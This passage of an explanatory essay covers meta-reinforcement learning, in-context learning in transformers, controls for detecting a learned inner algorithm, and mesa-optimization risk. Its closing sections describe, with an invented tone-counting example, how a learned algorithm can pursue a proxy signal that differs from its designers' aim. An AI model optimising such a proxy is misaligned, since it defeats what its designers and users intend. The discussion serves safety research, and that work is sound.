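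Copying an expert would not work as well. In the Dark Room environment, for example, an agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid for 20 steps. It knows its own position but can only find out where the goal is by receiving a reward. An expert that already knows the goal walks straight to it, so its records give a network no examples of searching or of what to do after failing to find the goal.

Laskin and colleagues tried their method in a larger grid with a single reward, in a room where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door (6,561 possible combinations), and in a simulated water maze that the agent saw only as images. They report that the transformers learned new tasks without changing their weights, and needed less experience than the algorithms they had copied. This may be because the original algorithms started each task from scratch, while the transformers had trained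 on many tasks of the same kind.

The clearest comparison with RL² used a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The odd-numbered arms were the better ones 95 per cent of the time during training, but the even-numbered arms were during the test. RL² and the distilled transformer both did well on bandits like those in training, but the transformer did better on the reversed ones. A network trained on expert records did badly in both cases.

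The result makes sense if the RL² network had learned from reward to expect the good arm to be odd-numbered, as a Bayesian would after such training. The transformer had copied UCB, which starts with no preference among arms, so it may have had a weaker preference. An agent that behaves closer to Bayes-optimally on its training tasks can therefore do worse when the tasks change.

Distillation shows that a network can learn from reward through its activity even if reward did not train its weights. This weakens the meta-RL account's claim that a reward-based teacher is needed, and agrees with Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model, in which prediction trains the cortex. But the transformer copied an algorithm that people had written. The study is therefore good evidence that a transformer's activity can carry out reinforcement learning, but little evidence about whether such learning arises when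 a network isn't trained to copy it.

### What changes with language models

Language models learn to predict text, and they can pick up a task from instructions or examples in their input without any change in weights, which is called in-context learning. According to the 2025 analysis of prompt tuning, this ability comes from a training loop that resets the network's memory, presents a sequence from some task, and adjusts the weights to predict the sequence better. Training on text resembles this loop if each document counts as a sample from its own task.

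In-context reinforcement learning is more demanding than learning from examples, because the model has to discover correct behaviour by trying actions and observing rewards. Large models trained on many tasks do not necessarily acquire this ability. Laskin and colleagues note that Gato, a single network that performs tasks in many environments, needed an expert demonstration in its input to adapt to a new task, and that a transformer that plays many Atari games needed further training of its weights. They attribute these limitations to the training data, which either showed no learning or came in pieces too short to show it. Text might be better training data, since it includes accounts of people trying things, failing and changing their approach, but this is speculation about the data, not evidence of what any model has learned from it.

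A bandit task written as text would be a simple test of whether a language model can learn from reward in context. The model names an arm, a program adds the outcome to the text, and the cycle repeats. If the choices improve, the model has learned. The source of the learning procedure would still be unclear, because the model's training text may have included descriptions of bandit strategies, and the model could be applying one. Invented rewards and unfamiliar relations between the arms would make a remembered strategy less useful.

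Researchers could also look inside the model for the quantities that reinforcement learning uses, such as the value of each arm or the prediction error after each outcome. Finding them would not prove that the model uses them. The prediction error, for example, is a simple function of the history in the model's input, so a sufficiently flexible decoder could calculate it from the model's activity even if the model never used it. The same problem weakened Mikulik and colleagues' comparison of states.

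A fair study would apply the same decoder to a network with random weights as a control, then change the decoded signal and test whether behaviour changes. If raising the supposed prediction error made the model choose the left arm more often, but only when it had just pulled that arm, the model would probably be using the signal to learn. Wang and Kurth-Nelson ran a test of this kind when they suppressed two volatility-tracking units.

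### The argument over spontaneous emergence

In 2020 a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of advanced AI, brought the theory to a wider audience. The post, *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, summarises an interview in which Botvinick, who led neuroscience research at DeepMind, described starting with one learning algorithm and seeing another emerge "out of thin air". Its author understood him to mean that learning systems tend strongly to produce other learning systems. One reader thought it remarkable that learning continued after the weights were frozen, and took this as evidence that training could easily create a second optimiser inside a network.

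Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, replied that the result was "extremely basic RL theory". In any task with hidden information, the best policy depends on the history of observations. In a bandit task, the agent cannot see which arm is best, so it has to find out from outcomes. The reward fed into the network is one more observation that it responds to. Shah accepted that this could be called learning and that it took place in the network's activity. He objected to readers treating an expected result as important news, and the reader who had found the result remarkable became less sure after reading his comment.

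The objection is, in effect, that the network recognises its task. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) describes a recurrent network trained by a standard method as a learned reinforcement learning algorithm or, equally, as an ordinary policy for a problem in which the hidden information is the current task. Both descriptions also fit the earlier example of an arm with an unknown payoff.

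Another commenter asked whether the networks might be following a crude rule, such as usually picking the image that had recently brought the most reward. A reply pointed to research suggesting that trained networks track the quantities a Bayesian would need, which a crude rule would not do. Evidence from Mikulik and colleagues supports the reply for small tasks. In the simplest bandits, however, a running count of the evidence is both a crude rule and the optimal strategy, so there is no difference between the two explanations.

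Shah showed what the best policy does, but not that training will find it. Duan and colleagues' 50-arm network had the capacity for a better policy that training did not find, and 36 of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's 50 networks fell short on Harlow's task. Successful training was therefore informative, even though theory had predicted how a successful network would behave.

"Spontaneous" is a misleading word for most of these results. According to the post, the DeepMind researchers were not trying to build a meta-learning system when they first noticed the effect. But in the 2016 papers, both groups deliberately supplied the memory, the reward input and the varied tasks, although nobody wrote the inner algorithm itself.

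### Testing for an inner algorithm

Researchers have tested some of the conditions for an inner algorithm more directly than others.

| Condition | What happens without it | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that lasts through the task | Networks with too little memory cannot match the optimal strategy (Mikulik and colleagues) | Yes, if outcomes reveal the task gradually |
| Reward as an input | Performance falls to chance in bandits and the two-step task (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, if nothing else reveals the task |
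| Varied tasks | A fixed policy earns as much as an adaptive one | Yes, by argument |
| Reward as the trainer of the weights | Transformers still learn in context (Laskin and colleagues) | No |

The second row depends on the task, because an agent that could see a light above the better arm would not need reward as an input. Laskin and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing environments in which the task was hard to infer from observations.

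The basic test is to freeze the weights, change the task and watch for improvement. It needs some controls before it can distinguish an inner algorithm from other explanations:

1. Clear the agent's memory before each new task. Performance should fall back to its starting level, or some of the apparent learning is left over from the task before.
2. Compare the agent with a fixed policy, a simple rule and the best possible strategy.
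3. Replace the rewards in the input with rewards from unrelated episodes. Any improvement that depends on reward should disappear.
4. Change the tasks in stages, first to new examples from the training family and then to tasks with a different structure.

For example, in a two-armed bandit with payoff probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, an agent that levels off at 75 per cent correct does no better than the win-stay, lose-shift rule, which adapts to the last outcome but does not accumulate evidence across trials.

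The third control is especially useful for distilled transformers because the play in their training histories improved over time. A network might therefore play better later in an episode regardless of the rewards it had received. RECOLLECT's end-of-episode signal raised a similar concern.

The fourth control addresses the objection about recognition but cannot fully refute it. An agent that copes with new payoff values may still depend on a familiar relation between the arms. If it also copes with new relations, it can recognise such a wide range of tasks that the distinction between recognising and learning matters less. Failure at this stage would show how far the agent's inner algorithm extends, but would not mean that it has none.

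### Can a learned algorithm pursue a different aim?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) examines the safety risks of learned inner algorithms. It distinguishes systems that are only the product of optimisation, such as a typical image classifier, from systems that also run an optimisation algorithm themselves. When training produces a network that does this, the paper calls the training procedure the base optimizer and the network the mesa-optimizer. The base optimizer's safety properties may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer. The inner alignment problem is to find out what objective the mesa-optimizer will have and make it match the intended one.

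A learned learning algorithm is not automatically a mesa-optimizer. The single unit that solves the bandit keeps a running total without comparing plans or searching. One LessWrong commenter who agreed with Shah said the main reason not to connect the DeepMind result with mesa-optimization was that it showed how the networks behaved and was not evidence about their internal structure. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's 32-state task comes closer, but the behaviour there still does not show that the network compared routes.

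An inner algorithm can also go wrong without searching. Suppose a designer trains an agent on the same bandit, with a tone after every win. The agent could learn to count either wins or tones. Both rules earn the same reward in training, so training does not favor the intended one. The designer then freezes the weights and changes the task so that the tone sounds only after losses. An agent that counts wins is unaffected, but one that counts tones treats every loss as a win. It learns as efficiently as before, but its choices gradually shift to the arm that produces more tones, which is now the worse arm. By the tenth choice it picks that arm 95 per cent of the time, and its average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.275.

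This example is invented, but it partly resembles Wang and Kurth-Nelson's simulation of altered dopamine, in which the network's choices followed the altered signal. The network responded sensibly to its evidence, so the result doesn't prove that it had a separate aim. It does show that a learned algorithm improves according to the signal it receives, which may not be the quantity the designer cares about. This mismatch would be more serious in an agent that also planned, because the agent could find ways of producing the signal that never came up in training.

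The forum debate connected this question to brains. If the meta-RL account is right, the aims of a person's prefrontal algorithm could in principle differ from those of the dopamine system that trains it. One commenter wondered why people function as well as they do if such mismatches are common, and suspected that the brain somehow limits the damage. Another replied that a mismatch need not look like a malfunction, since agents with quite different goals often need the same things to reach them. If the reply is right, ordinary competence is poor evidence that the two aims agree.

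On the gating account, the danger is instead that an agent can learn to ignore a kind of information that never mattered in training. If a warning signal was always harmless in training, the gate may stay closed when a warning does matter, leaving the agent with nothing in memory to act on. A gating policy is easier to inspect than a learned algorithm spread across a network's activity. In WorkMATe, a designer can record every gating action and read which stimulus each block holds. But a record that the agent had stored the tone would not show whether it was using the tone as evidence of reward or treating it as the goal. To find out, the designer would have to separate the tone from the reward and see which the agent came to favour.
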